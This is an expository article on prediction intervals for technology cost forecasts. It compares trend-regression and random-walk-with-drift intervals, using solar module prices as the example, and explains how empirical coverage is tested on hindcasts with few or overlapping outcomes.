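# Empirical coverage of prediction intervals from fitted technology trends

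## Prediction intervals and what coverage measures

The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, sometimes for decades, and forecasters extend these trends to estimate future costs. Because an estimate will almost certainly be somewhat wrong, a careful forecaster adds a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, commonly 80, 90 or 95 percent. This probability is the interval's nominal coverage. Empirical coverage is the share of realized values that fall inside their intervals, and it can be much lower than the nominal coverage.

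Solar photovoltaic modules, for example, fell in price by about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2013, to $0.82 per watt of capacity. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) projects the price forward from there. For 2023, its formula gives a median of about $0.30 and a 90 percent interval from $0.09 to $1.00, in 2013 dollars. The formula allows for a tendency of good years to follow good years. If each year's shock is instead treated as independent of the last, the same price record gives a 90 percent interval from $0.12 to $0.74. A 2023 price between $0.12 and $0.74 would fall inside both intervals, so that one price might not distinguish between them, and it could not show that either has 90 percent coverage.

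### Working in logarithms

When a price falls by a constant percentage each year, it follows a curve that is steep at first and then nearly flat, but its logarithm falls in a straight line. If the price in year t is p_t = p_0·e^(μt), then log p_t = log p_0 + μt, and the slope μ is the yearly change in the logarithm. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.10, a fall of just under 10 percent a year.

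The scatter around the line is a second reason for using logs. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars. A 10 percent deviation was then $191, but by 2013 it was eight cents. The first few years would therefore dominate a line fitted to raw dollars, whereas in logs the two deviations are the same size. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) adds that when a series cannot go below zero and grows by steady percentages, the errors of a model fitted in the original units tend to skew right, with a few very large values on the high side. Taking logs usually makes them more symmetric.

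The forecaster computes the interval in logs, where it is symmetric. For solar in 2023, it extends 1.2 log units on either side of the median forecast of 30 cents. Adding 1.2 to the logarithm of a price multiplies the price by e^1.2, or about 3.3, and subtracting 1.2 divides it by the same factor. In dollars, the interval therefore extends 70 cents above the median forecast but only 21 cents below it, and its lower end can never be negative.

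A 90 percent interval for the logarithm of the price remains a 90 percent interval after this conversion to dollars, because the logarithm lies between two limits exactly when the price lies between their antilogs. Central forecasts need more care. Chatfield warns that an unbiased forecast of the logarithm becomes a biased forecast of the quantity itself. The conversion preserves the median but not the mean, which is why Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost. For solar in 2023, the long upper tail would raise the mean to about 39 cents.

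Any such interval has a forecast origin and a forecast horizon. The origin is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast, using only data available up to then; here it is 2013. The horizon, written τ, is the time from the origin to the date forecast, here ten years. Under the same solar formula, the factor grows with τ, from about 1.3 at one year to 3.3 at ten and 5.5 at seventeen. The upper limit for 2030, seventeen years after the origin, is 82 cents, the same as the 2013 price. This is why Farmer and Lafond stated that modules had roughly a 5 percent chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013, even though their price had been falling by a tenth every year.

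### Future values and fixed parameters

Chatfield uses "confidence interval" for an interval around a fixed number that nobody can observe directly, such as the true long-run rate at which solar prices fall, and "prediction interval" for one around a value that does not exist yet, such as next year's price. He separates the terms because a future value is still a random variable at the time of the forecast, so the probability statement is of a different kind.

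Prediction intervals are usually much wider than confidence intervals for the mean. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) gives the textbook prediction interval for one further draw from a normal distribution as the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of s·√((n+1)/n), where s is the standard deviation of the n past values. The matching confidence interval for the mean uses s·√(1/n) instead. The solar record has 33 yearly changes in the log price, with mean −0.10 and standard deviation 0.15. If those changes are treated as independent, the 90 percent confidence interval for the long-run average puts the yearly fall between about 5 and 13 percent. The 90 percent prediction interval for the next single year runs from a fall of 30 percent to a rise of 17 percent, which is nearly six times as wide in logs. A hundred times more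 data would shrink the confidence interval to about a tenth of its width but leave the prediction interval almost unchanged, because a better estimate of the average does not reduce the variation from year to year.

A confidence band is a range for the fitted trend line itself, while a prediction interval also includes the scatter of new observations around the line. Both look like a shaded funnel on a chart, and some charts of AI progress show only the confidence band. A reader who mistakes a 90 percent confidence band for a prediction interval will find far more than a tenth of new observations outside it, even when the band is correct for the trend line.

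Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals because the terms have been used loosely. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Frank Proschan. Ronald Fisher had derived such an interval nearly two decades earlier without using the name. Some authors kept calling it a confidence interval even after 1953. Chatfield found that usage in a 1986 forecasting textbook, so with older forecasts it is worth checking which kind of interval the author computed.

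### Coverage belongs to the procedure

Write X for the past data, Y for the future value and PI(X) for the interval that some procedure computes from the data. The procedure is exact, in the terms of Tian and colleagues, if

Pr[Y ∈ PI(X)] = 1 − α,

where 1 − α is the nominal coverage, so that α = 0.10 for a 90 percent interval. If the probability is at least 1 − α, the procedure is conservative. If it merely approaches 1 − α as the data grow, the procedure is asymptotically correct, which is cold comfort to someone with fifteen annual observations.

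The probability in that formula is taken over the past data as well as the future value. Had chance played out differently, solar power would have had a different price record up to 2013, and therefore a different interval, and a different price in 2023. A record that happens to be calm gives a narrow interval, which will contain the future price less than 90 percent of the time, while a turbulent record gives a wide interval, which will contain it more often than that. The 2021 paper on the likelihood ratio statistic distinguishes coverage given the particular data in hand, which varies with those data, from coverage averaged over all the data sets that might have arisen, which Tian and colleagues call "a fixed property of a prediction interval procedure". The 90 percent refers to the average, so inspecting a single interval cannot confirm it.

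One miss is therefore weak evidence against a forecasting procedure. A sound 90 percent procedure misses one time in ten, and across ten unrelated forecasts it has a 65 percent chance of at least one miss. A single hit is even weaker evidence in a procedure's favor, since a procedure that covers only half of outcomes will still produce a hit half the time. A miss by an enormous distance, however, may well discredit the model behind the interval. When a chart draws an interval for every future year, each interval applies only to its own year. The chance that at least one year falls outside its interval is higher than the chance for any single year, and much higher in Chatfield's example of monthly sales forecasts, so one point outside the intervals on a long fan chart is not surprising.

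Nobody can replay history, so forecasters look for substitutes: other series, or the same series forecast from earlier origins. Farmer and Lafond, for instance, went back to past dates and forecast 53 technologies as if they did not know what followed. The scoring itself is just counting. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines the coverage rate over T forecasts as

(1/T) · Σ 1(l_t ≤ z_t ≤ u_t),

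where l_t and u_t are the lower and upper limits, z_t is the realized value, and the indicator 1(·) equals one when the value lies inside and zero otherwise. If 90 percent intervals contain 72 of 100 realized values, empirical coverage is 72 percent. The shortfall is undercoverage, the sign of intervals that are too narrow or off centre.

Empirical coverage also depends on how results are averaged. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025), a study of mortality forecasts, scores 80 and 95 percent intervals at horizons of one to twenty years. Its test period supplies twenty forecast years at the one-year horizon but only one at the twenty-year horizon. The study also reports the absolute gap between empirical and nominal coverage, which hides the direction of the error. Coverage of 70 percent and coverage of 90 percent are both ten points from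 a nominal 80, but only the first would give a planner more misses than expected. Averaging over horizons can also hide errors, because one-year intervals that are too wide may offset twenty-year intervals that are far too narrow. The R package presented in *conformalForecast* (2026) makes this easy to avoid by returning coverage separately for each horizon, along with the interval widths.

### Why width has to be reported as well

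Prediction intervals can have high coverage and still be uninformative. A forecaster could achieve coverage close to 100 percent by making every interval extremely wide, such as a range from a hundredth of a cent to a million dollars for the 2023 price of solar modules. Even coverage of exactly 90 percent can be uninformative, because a forecaster could reach it by giving a range that wide nine times out of ten and an impossible range the tenth time.

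The problem also occurs in practice, in less contrived forms. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated four forecasters over 10,000 rounds. Each round drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ. The "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every time, with variance 2. Both are calibrated in the everyday sense used in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004), which is that events with a forecast probability p happen with frequency p. Coverage alone would therefore rank the two as equals, even though the climatological forecaster's 90 percent intervals are 41 percent wider.

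Another of the four forecasters is more worrying for anyone who pools many series. This one assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred half a unit too high, another's are centred half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but spread too widely. If the students give 90 percent intervals, the first two each cover 86 percent of outcomes and the third covers 97 percent. Pooled coverage is 89 percent, which almost anyone would accept, although every forecast has the wrong centre or spread. Average coverage across fifty technologies can therefore be good even when coverage for some of them is poor.

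Gneiting and colleagues advise maximizing sharpness, meaning the concentration of the forecasts, subject to calibration. This means getting the coverage right and then preferring the narrowest intervals. Forecasters often combine the two in the interval score, where lower is better. It equals the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times its distance from the nearer bound. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) notes that narrower intervals score better when coverage is equal. For a 90 percent interval the multiplier is 20, which is a severe penalty. If the price lands inside both of the solar intervals discussed earlier, the narrower one scores about 0.6 lower, measured in logs. If the price lands outside the narrower interval by as little as 3 percent, the penalty cancels that advantage.

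A single score has the drawback of fixing the trade-off between width and misses in advance. In *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) prefer to vary how tight the forecaster's intervals are, plot average width against the average distance by which outcomes fall outside, and compare whole curves. Reporting coverage and average width side by side is probably enough for most purposes.

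Width matters to users because they have to act on the range. A manufacturer sets aside cash and spare parts according to the interval for future warranty claims, one of the uses that Tian and colleagues mention. Chatfield's sales manager must weigh the cost of unsold stock against the loss from unmet demand. An interval that is too wide ties up money, and one that actually achieves 95 percent coverage may be too wide to be of much practical use, which is partly why Chatfield settles for 90 or perhaps 80 percent.

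The harm from too narrow an interval is harder to notice, because the plan built on it looks complete. Suppose the wider of the two solar intervals is correct and a planner in 2013 uses the narrower one, $0.12 to $0.74. The true coverage of that "90 percent" interval is then about 78 percent, so the price has more than a one in five chance of falling outside it, instead of the one in ten the planner expects. The chance of a price above $0.74, which the plan doesn't cover, is 11 percent instead of 5 percent.

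## Intervals from a fitted line and from a random walk with drift

Forecasters usually extend a straight trend in logs in one of two ways. A trend regression fits a least-squares line to the log price over time and extends it. A random walk with drift starts from the latest log price and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead. The two methods often give similar central forecasts, but their intervals may differ. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a textbook chapter, fits a model of each kind to the same record of visitor numbers. Both models estimate growth of about 0.17 million people a year, but the random-walk model has much wider prediction intervals.

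Both intervals have the form that Chatfield gives for most intervals used in practice, which is the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error. Finding that standard deviation is most of the work. It depends on what one assumes will happen after a year when the price was unusually high or low.

### The interval around a fitted line

Trend regression assumes that y = a + μx + e, where y is the log price, x is the year and e is scatter, drawn independently each year from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The least-squares line passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ), so the forecast for a future year x₀ is ȳ + μ̂(x₀ − x̄), where μ̂ is the estimated slope.

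The price in year x₀ will scatter around the true line with variance σ². The average level ȳ comes from only n observations, which adds σ²/n. The estimated slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)² measures how widely the past years spread around their average x̄. A slope error shifts the forecast in proportion to the distance between x₀ and x̄, so it adds σ²(x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx. These errors are independent, so their variances add.

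The forecaster does not know σ and has to substitute s, the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2. Because s is itself uncertain, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. The prediction interval is

ŷ₀ ± t(n−2) · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

OpenStax's *Predictions and Prediction Intervals* gives the formula with a t multiplier. *Forecasting with regression* uses the normal value of 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, and adds that exact calculation matters most when the record is short. With 16 observations, the 90 percent t multiplier is 1.76, so using the normal value of 1.645 would make the interval about 7 percent too narrow in logs. Dropping the leading 1 under the square root gives the confidence band for the line.

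### The interval for a random walk with drift

The random walk with drift replaces the line with a rule for moving from one year to the next:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + ε_t.

Each year the log price changes by the drift μ plus a shock ε_t, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Adding these changes from year 0 gives y_t = y₀ + μt + (ε₁ + … + ε_t). As Farmer and Lafond point out, this differs from the regression model only in the last term, which is the sum of every shock so far instead of the current year's scatter alone.

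Suppose a shortage of some raw material pushes a price 15 percent above its trend for a year. In the regression model, the price is expected to return to the old line the next year. In the random walk, the price falls at its usual rate from the new, higher level, so every later price is 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The random walk is a more natural model of a new manufacturing process, which changes the starting point for all later improvements, than of a shortage.

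To forecast τ years ahead, one adds μ̂τ to the latest log price, where μ̂ is the average of the last m yearly changes. The price τ years from now will equal today's log price plus μτ plus τ new shocks, so the forecast error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + (ε_{t+1} + … + ε_{t+τ}).

The future shocks are independent, each with variance K², so together they contribute τK². The average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which contributes τ²K²/m. The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m). Farmer and Lafond then replace K with its estimate K̂, the sample standard deviation of the m changes, and obtain the interval

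y_t + μ̂τ ± t(m−1) · K̂ · √(τ + τ²/m).

This version, with independent shocks, gave the narrower of the two solar intervals for 2023.

Some software leaves out the τ²/m term. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post republished on R-bloggers, shows that Arima and rwf, two functions in the same R forecasting package, fit this model but give different intervals because only rwf allows for error in the estimated drift. Chatfield considers such estimation error minor in long records, but perhaps not in those with fewer than about 50 observations, and nearly all technology records are that short.

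Estimation error also changes how the two intervals grow with the forecast horizon τ. If the forecaster knew every parameter, the regression interval would have the same width at every horizon, while the random walk's error variance would grow in proportion to τ. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that when the parameters are estimated, both variances eventually grow with the square of the horizon. A regression interval can therefore widen with the horizon even if the forecaster has not allowed for accumulating shocks.

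### Sixteen annual prices, ten years ahead

Suppose a record has 16 annual prices, and so 15 yearly changes, and that s and K̂ both equal 0.15, about the volatility of solar modules. If the years are numbered 1 to 16, x̄ is 8.5, Sxx is 340, and a forecast ten years past the end of the record has x₀ = 26. The regression terms under the square root are 1, 0.06 and 17.5²/340 = 0.90. They sum to 1.96, which has a square root of 1.40. Multiplying this by the t value of 1.76 and by s gives 0.37 in logs, so the 90 percent interval extends a factor of e^0.37, or 1.45, either side of the median.

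For the random walk, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/15 = 16.7, and its square root is 4.08. The multiplier is again 1.76, because both methods happen to leave 14 degrees of freedom. The interval's half-width is 1.08 in logs, or a factor of 2.9. Leaving out the error in the drift would reduce the factor to 2.3.

If the latest price is $1.00 and lies on the fitted line, and the log price has been falling by 0.10 a year, both methods give a median of 37 cents ten years ahead. The regression interval runs from 25 to 53 cents and the random-walk interval from 13 cents to $1.08. A planner using the regression interval would treat a halving of the price as close to certain, while the random-walk interval includes the possibility that the price does not fall at all.

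Much of the gap comes from the future shocks, but the two methods also give different standard errors for the yearly rate estimated from 16 prices. The standard error is 0.15/√340, or 0.8 percentage points, for the regression and 0.15/√15, or 3.9 points, for the random walk. With independent scatter, every observation helps to estimate the slope, whereas the average change in a random walk depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel when the changes are added up.

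### When the series is really a random walk

A line fitted to a random walk will still produce a plausible chart. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that regressing random walks with no drift on time gives an R² of about 0.44, however long the series. The residuals keep only about 14 percent of the original variation, and the usual tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. The line is fitted to the accumulated shocks, so the scatter around it looks much smaller than the uncertainty about where the series will go next.

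Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out how large the forecast errors then are. For a line fitted to n points of a random walk, the error variance τ years ahead is approximately

K²(2n/15 + 6τ/5 + 6τ²/(5n)).

The first term arises because a random walk has usually moved away from the fitted line by the end of the record, so the forecast starts from the wrong value. The other terms combine the future shocks with the error in the slope. With 16 points and a ten-year horizon, the approximation gives 21.6K², and the exact year-by-year sum of the shocks gives 20.5K².

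That is only moderately worse than the 16.7K² of the random-walk forecast, so the fitted line is a tolerable point forecast even when its assumptions are false. Its interval, however, is much too narrow. On random-walk data s² averages K²(n + 2)/15, or 1.2K² for 16 points, which is also why it was reasonable to set s and K̂ equal in the example. The regression formula multiplies s² by 1.96, which gives an error variance of about 2.4K², but the true variance is more than eight times as large.

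In units of K, the nominal 90 percent interval extends 1.76 × √2.36 = 2.7 either side of the forecast, while the actual error has a standard deviation of √20.5 = 4.5. The interval therefore reaches only 0.6 standard deviations each way, which covers 45 percent of a normal distribution. s also varies a good deal from one random walk to the next, which lowers coverage to about 42 percent. The same calculation for shorter horizons gives the last column below.

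| Forecast horizon | Regression interval, factor either way | Random-walk interval, factor either way | Coverage of the 90 percent regression interval on random-walk data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.35 | 1.31 | 78 percent |
| 5 years | 1.39 | 1.98 | 53 percent |
| 10 years | 1.45 | 2.94 | 42 percent |

At one year, the regression interval is slightly wider than the random-walk interval but still has less than its nominal coverage, because it is centred on the fitted line and the price has moved away from that line. A longer record helps little, and even with 100 annual points, coverage ten years ahead would be only about 60 percent.

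Clements and Hendry's simulations show that fitting a line also understates the uncertainty in the growth rate. They generated series of 100 observations from a random walk growing 2.5 percent a period, with shocks of 5 percent, and fitted a line to each. The standard error of the growth rate from the regressions was about 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied from series to series with a standard deviation of 0.51 points, about twelve times as large.

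In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) fitted one line to the logarithm of US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s. They extended both to 1987, with bands meant to hold about 95 percent of outcomes if output kept returning to a fixed line. The two forecasts were not close to each other or to actual output, and the bands did not give a reliable range. Stock and Watson take this as a reason to let the trend vary randomly. The failure does not prove that output follows a random walk, because growth slowed in the early 1970s and a single lasting change of slope would also have made these forecasts fail.

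The opposite mistake is to use a random-walk interval on a series that returns to a line. If the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.15, yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 0.21, because each change contains the scatter of two years. The ten-year interval then extends a factor of about 4.6 above and below the random-walk forecast, although a factor of 1.7 around the same forecast would be enough for 90 percent coverage. The wider interval will contain nearly every outcome, so it will be of little use to a planner who needs to rule something out.

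### Why a short record cannot settle the choice

One remedy is to test which model fits. Suppose the deviation from the trend in year t is d_t = ρd_{t−1} plus a new shock. If ρ is 0, a shock affects only the year in which it occurs, as the trend regression assumes. If ρ is 1, its effect never fades, and the series is a random walk with drift. A unit-root test checks whether there is enough evidence to reject ρ = 1.

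Intermediate values of ρ are hard to distinguish from 1. At ρ = 0.8, about half of a shock remains after three years and a tenth after ten. The series returns to its line, but it will do so only a handful of times at most in sixteen years. The test therefore has low power, meaning that it will usually fail to reject a random walk even when the series isn't one. Farmer and Lafond's cost records often have only 15 or 20 points, and they judged most of the records much too short for unit-root tests to be effective. Stock and Watson had decades of quarterly data and still held that no finite series can settle the question with certainty.

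Other diagnostics can at least show that something is wrong with the regression. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that standard F tests are poor at distinguishing the two models, but that the Durbin-Watson statistic is informative. This statistic is the sum of squared year-to-year changes in the residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is near 2 when the scatter is independent and near 0 when the residuals wander slowly. In the 16-point example, equal values of s and K̂ imply a figure of about 1, low enough to cast doubt on independent scatter and hence on the regression interval. It does not establish a random walk, because a series that closes a third of its gap to the line each year could easily give the same figure, and in such a series a shock would almost vanish within ten years.

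Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, faced this problem in data on 51 products and technologies. They related cost to cumulative production instead of time, but the choice between levels and yearly changes is the same. In about half the cases, the regression in levels had a Durbin-Watson statistic below its R², a common warning of a spurious fit. Their other checks also favoured yearly changes, but they did not consider this proof because the tests behave unpredictably in small samples.

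Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk mainly because it gave more accurate forecasts on average across their technologies than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. The errors were also consistent with permanent shocks. They thought it natural that errors should grow with the horizon even when the forecaster knows the parameters perfectly. The model also makes testing easier, because dividing each error by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) puts all technologies and horizons on one scale, so dozens of short records can be tested together. Earlier work with fitted lines had needed ad hoc assumptions to combine horizons. Of these reasons, only the forecasting record is evidence that the model is true.

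Another argument for the random walk is that it may forecast well even when it is the wrong model. In Clements and Hendry's simulations with slowly fading deviations (ρ = 0.9), the random walk with drift beat the correct model whenever the record had fewer than 50 observations. Its point forecast requires estimating one parameter, while the correct model's requires three, and with so little data the extra estimation error outweighed the benefit of using the correct model. Conversely, when the true process was a random walk whose shocks were mostly reversed in the following period, the fitted line did better in records of under 100 observations.

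Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, argue against always choosing the random walk because they found that testing for a unit root first and then choosing a model routinely improves forecast accuracy compared with always working in changes. They measured the accuracy of point forecasts, though, and the choice of model affects the interval's width far more than its centre. In any case, a test that seldom rejects the random walk would still select it for most short technology records.

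One weakness of the random walk is its reliance on the latest price. In the 16-point example, a final price recorded 10 percent too high raises the ten-year forecast by 17 percent, because it raises both the starting point and the estimated drift. The same error raises the regression forecast by about 4 percent. If much of the year-to-year movement in a record is measurement error, which does not carry over to the next year, the case for the fitted line is stronger than the forecasting results alone suggest.

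Real series can also fall between the two models. Clements and Hendry fitted both to British national income from 1870 to 1993 and drew conventional 95 percent intervals for forecasts 25 to 100 years ahead. The regression intervals were generally too narrow and the random-walk intervals too wide.

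## Testing coverage on past forecasts, and what few forecasts can show

Fifteen or twenty prices are seldom enough to identify the right model, but they can be used to check how well a model's prediction intervals would have performed. The usual method is hindcasting, which means making a forecast as if from a past date and scoring it against what followed. Farmer and Lafond chose hindcasting over measuring how closely a model matches the data it was fitted to, partly because a model can fit the noise in past prices and still forecast badly.

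### Moving the forecast origin

For example, a forecaster might have a technology's annual prices for years 1 to 15 and estimate drift and volatility from the latest five yearly changes, so that the estimation window m is 5. The first forecast origin is year 6, the earliest year with five changes before it. Using only the prices up to year 6, the forecaster computes a 90 percent interval for each year from 7 to 15, and records a hit if the realized price falls inside the interval and a miss otherwise. The forecaster then moves the origin to year 7, replaces the oldest change in the window with the newest, and computes new intervals for years 8 to 15. This continues until year 14, the last origin with a later price to check.

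This produces nine forecasts at a horizon of one year, eight at two years, and so on down to one at nine years, for a total of 45. The forecaster counts the hits separately for each horizon, because an average across horizons could hide poor coverage at the longer ones.

The window can also grow as the origin moves. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tried both versions on 136 economic series of roughly 150 years each. Starting after the first 48 years of data, they made one set of forecasts using only the latest 48 years at each origin and another using every year up to the origin. A growing window uses all the available data but adapts more slowly than a fixed one if the trend changes.

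When records are short, a longer window also leaves fewer forecasts to score, so Farmer and Lafond usually set m to 5, which they admit is very small. Such a test scores intervals based on five changes, whereas their solar forecast used 33. The results apply to the solar forecast only if the formula correctly describes how errors shrink as m grows, which needs to be tested separately.

### Testing the hit rate and the order of misses

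Bank regulators have a similar scoring problem. A bank reports its value-at-risk, a loss that its portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1 percent of days, and each trading day then adds one more outcome to the record. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that compares the observed share of misses with the promised share. If x of T forecasts miss and the promised miss rate is α, the test statistic is

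2·[(T − x)·log((1 − x/T)/(1 − α)) + x·log((x/T)/α)].

The likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the observed hit rate equals the stated rate, and it grows as the two diverge. In large samples, a value above 3.84 rejects the stated rate at the 5 percent level. If 90 percent intervals contain 72 of 100 outcomes, the statistic is 25.5, which is very strong evidence of undercoverage. If they contain seven of ten, the hit rate is almost the same, but the statistic is only 3.1 and the test does not reject the stated rate.

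*A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes a simpler alternative, which divides the difference between the observed and expected miss rates by its standard error, √(α(1 − α)/T). For three misses in ten this gives 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two tests give different results for the same record. Both thresholds are large-sample approximations, so the exact binomial probability is better for so few outcomes. A correct 90 percent procedure has three or more misses in ten about 7 percent of the time.

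Prediction intervals should have the right hit rate, and a miss should be no more likely after another miss than after a hit. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most earlier work tested only the hit rate. Suppose 20 one-year forecasts with 90 percent intervals include three misses, all in consecutive years. The hit rate of 85 percent is unremarkable, because a correct procedure misses at least three times in 20 about a third of the time. But three misses that fell at random would be consecutive only 1.6 percent of the time.

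Christoffersen's test for clustering compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. If the run of three misses in this example came in the middle of the record, two of the three forecasts that followed a miss also missed, compared with one of the sixteen that followed a hit. Runs like this often arise when volatility changes but the intervals do not widen quickly enough. Clements (2005) warns in *Interval Forecasts* that past errors may be a poor guide to current uncertainty when volatility changes. Clustering also matters because a planner may be able to absorb three bad years spread over two decades but not three in a row.

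### Using the size of each error

A record of hits and misses does not distinguish a price at the centre of the interval from one just inside its edge. The probability integral transform, which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred, keeps this information. For the wider solar forecast for 2023, the transform is 0.05 for a price of 9 cents, 0.5 for 30 cents and 0.95 for $1.00. A 90 percent interval contains the price when the transform lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and intervals of other nominal coverage correspond to other ranges, so the transform tests them all at once.

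If the forecast distributions are correct, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a large enough sample, as *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) explains. Intervals that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1, intervals that are too wide produce too many near 0.5, and off-centre forecasts push the values towards one end.

In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) recommend plotting a histogram of the values as well as running formal tests, because a rejection alone does not show what is wrong. They simulated 8,000 observations resembling daily financial returns, with volatility that rose and fell over time. One set of forecasts used the overall distribution of the first 4,000 observations, unchanged, to forecast the rest. The histogram was almost perfectly flat,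 so average coverage was close to correct at every level. Extreme values still came in clusters, because the forecasts were too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones.

The interval score summarizes performance in one number by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width. The penalty is set so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true percentiles. If the errors are normal and the forecasts are correctly centred, nominal 90 percent intervals that actually cover 70 percent of outcomes score about 26 percent worse on average than correct ones, and those that cover 99 percent score about as badly because they are much too wide.

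Smaller errors in coverage hardly affect the interval score, so a good score is no substitute for a table of coverage. Intervals that cover 80 percent of outcomes instead of 90 score only 8 percent worse, and a slightly better central forecast could make up the difference. In one of Lunsford and West's ten-year-ahead comparisons, two models had almost identical typical scores, although their 68 percent intervals had median coverage of 50 percent and 70 percent.

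Scores are also hard to combine across technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly volatility of the logarithm of cost is 0.38 for DRAM memory chips and 0.02 for US milk. Intervals for DRAM are therefore roughly 19 times as wide, and an average score over the two would mostly reflect DRAM. Lunsford and West avoid this problem by dividing each model's score by that of a simple benchmark model on the same series.

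### What ten, twenty or fifty outcomes can show

If eight of ten independent outcomes fall inside their 90 percent prediction intervals, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 44 to 97 percent. Exactly eight hits would occur 19 percent of the time if the true coverage were 90 percent and 23 percent of the time if it were 70 percent, so this result barely favors one over the other. Even ten hits in ten are consistent with true coverage as low as 69 percent. With 90 hits in 100, the confidence interval narrows to 82 to 95 percent.

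The table below gives the chance of detecting undercoverage with a one-sided test. The test rejects 90 percent coverage only if a procedure that achieves it would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing that many misses or more.

| Independent outcomes | Misses needed to reject 90 percent coverage | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 80 percent | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 70 percent |
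|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 percent | 16 percent |
| 10 | 4 | 12 percent | 35 percent |
| 20 | 5 | 37 percent | 76 percent |
| 50 | 10 | 56 percent | 96 percent |
| 100 | 16 | 87 percent | over 99 percent |

With ten outcomes, intervals with three times the stated miss rate will pass the test 65 percent of the time, so passing is weak evidence that the intervals are sound. Twenty outcomes are usually enough to detect an error that large. If true coverage is 80 percent, however, the test will detect the shortfall little more than half the time, even with fifty outcomes.

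Low power is a problem even for banks, which have far more data. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank that reports a 1 percent chance of losses exceeding a limit when the true chance is 3 percent. A test on one year of daily outcomes would detect the error only 65 percent of the time, and a test on two years about 90 percent. Later tests make better use of small samples. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) reports that its approach performed well in simulations with realistic sample sizes, but ten hits and misses are too few for any test to show much.

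Measuring the sizes of the errors can help more than refining a test that only counts misses. One way is to divide each error by its stated standard deviation, square the results and add them up. If the intervals cover 70 percent because the forecaster has understated the standard deviation of the errors by 37 percent, a 5 percent test based on this sum detects the problem about 70 percent of the time with ten independent normal errors, and about 90 percent of the time with 20. With ten errors, that is twice as often as counting misses. The gain depends on the errors being normal, and a single unusual year can dominate the sum, so it makes sense to report the hit count as well.

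Lunsford and West tested 68 percent intervals because outcomes in the tails are rare, and judging 90 or 95 percent intervals would probably need longer records than theirs. A correct 95 percent procedure has no misses in ten outcomes 60 percent of the time. Narrower intervals produce more misses, but they do not necessarily make the test more powerful. If a forecaster understates the standard deviation by the same 37 percent, nominal 68 percent intervals cover only 47 percent of outcomes. With 20 independent outcomes, the corresponding test detects this 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the 90 percent intervals. Good coverage at 68 percent also does not show whether the tails are right, and a planner who sets aside reserves mainly cares about the tails.

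### Overlapping forecasts and shared shocks

All of these calculations assume independent outcomes, but the outcomes in hindcasts are seldom independent. The 15-year record yields 45 forecasts, but only five are for five years ahead. Those five start from years 6 to 10, so they cover the nine yearly changes between year 6 and year 15, too few for two separate five-year periods. Consecutive forecasts share four of their five future years, and one sharp price rise in year 10 could make all but the last forecast miss.

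The overlap effect is easy to calculate when the window and the forecast horizon are both five years. The random-walk forecast then assumes that the logarithm will change as much over the next five years as it did over the last five, so its error is the difference between the actual changes in the two periods. If yearly shocks are independent, errors from successive origins have a correlation of 0.7. Even if the forecaster knows the volatility and the intervals are exactly right, a miss at one origin raises the chance of a miss at the next from 10 percent to almost 40 percent. Christoffersen's test, applied directly to such forecasts, would therefore tend to find clustering even when the intervals are correct.

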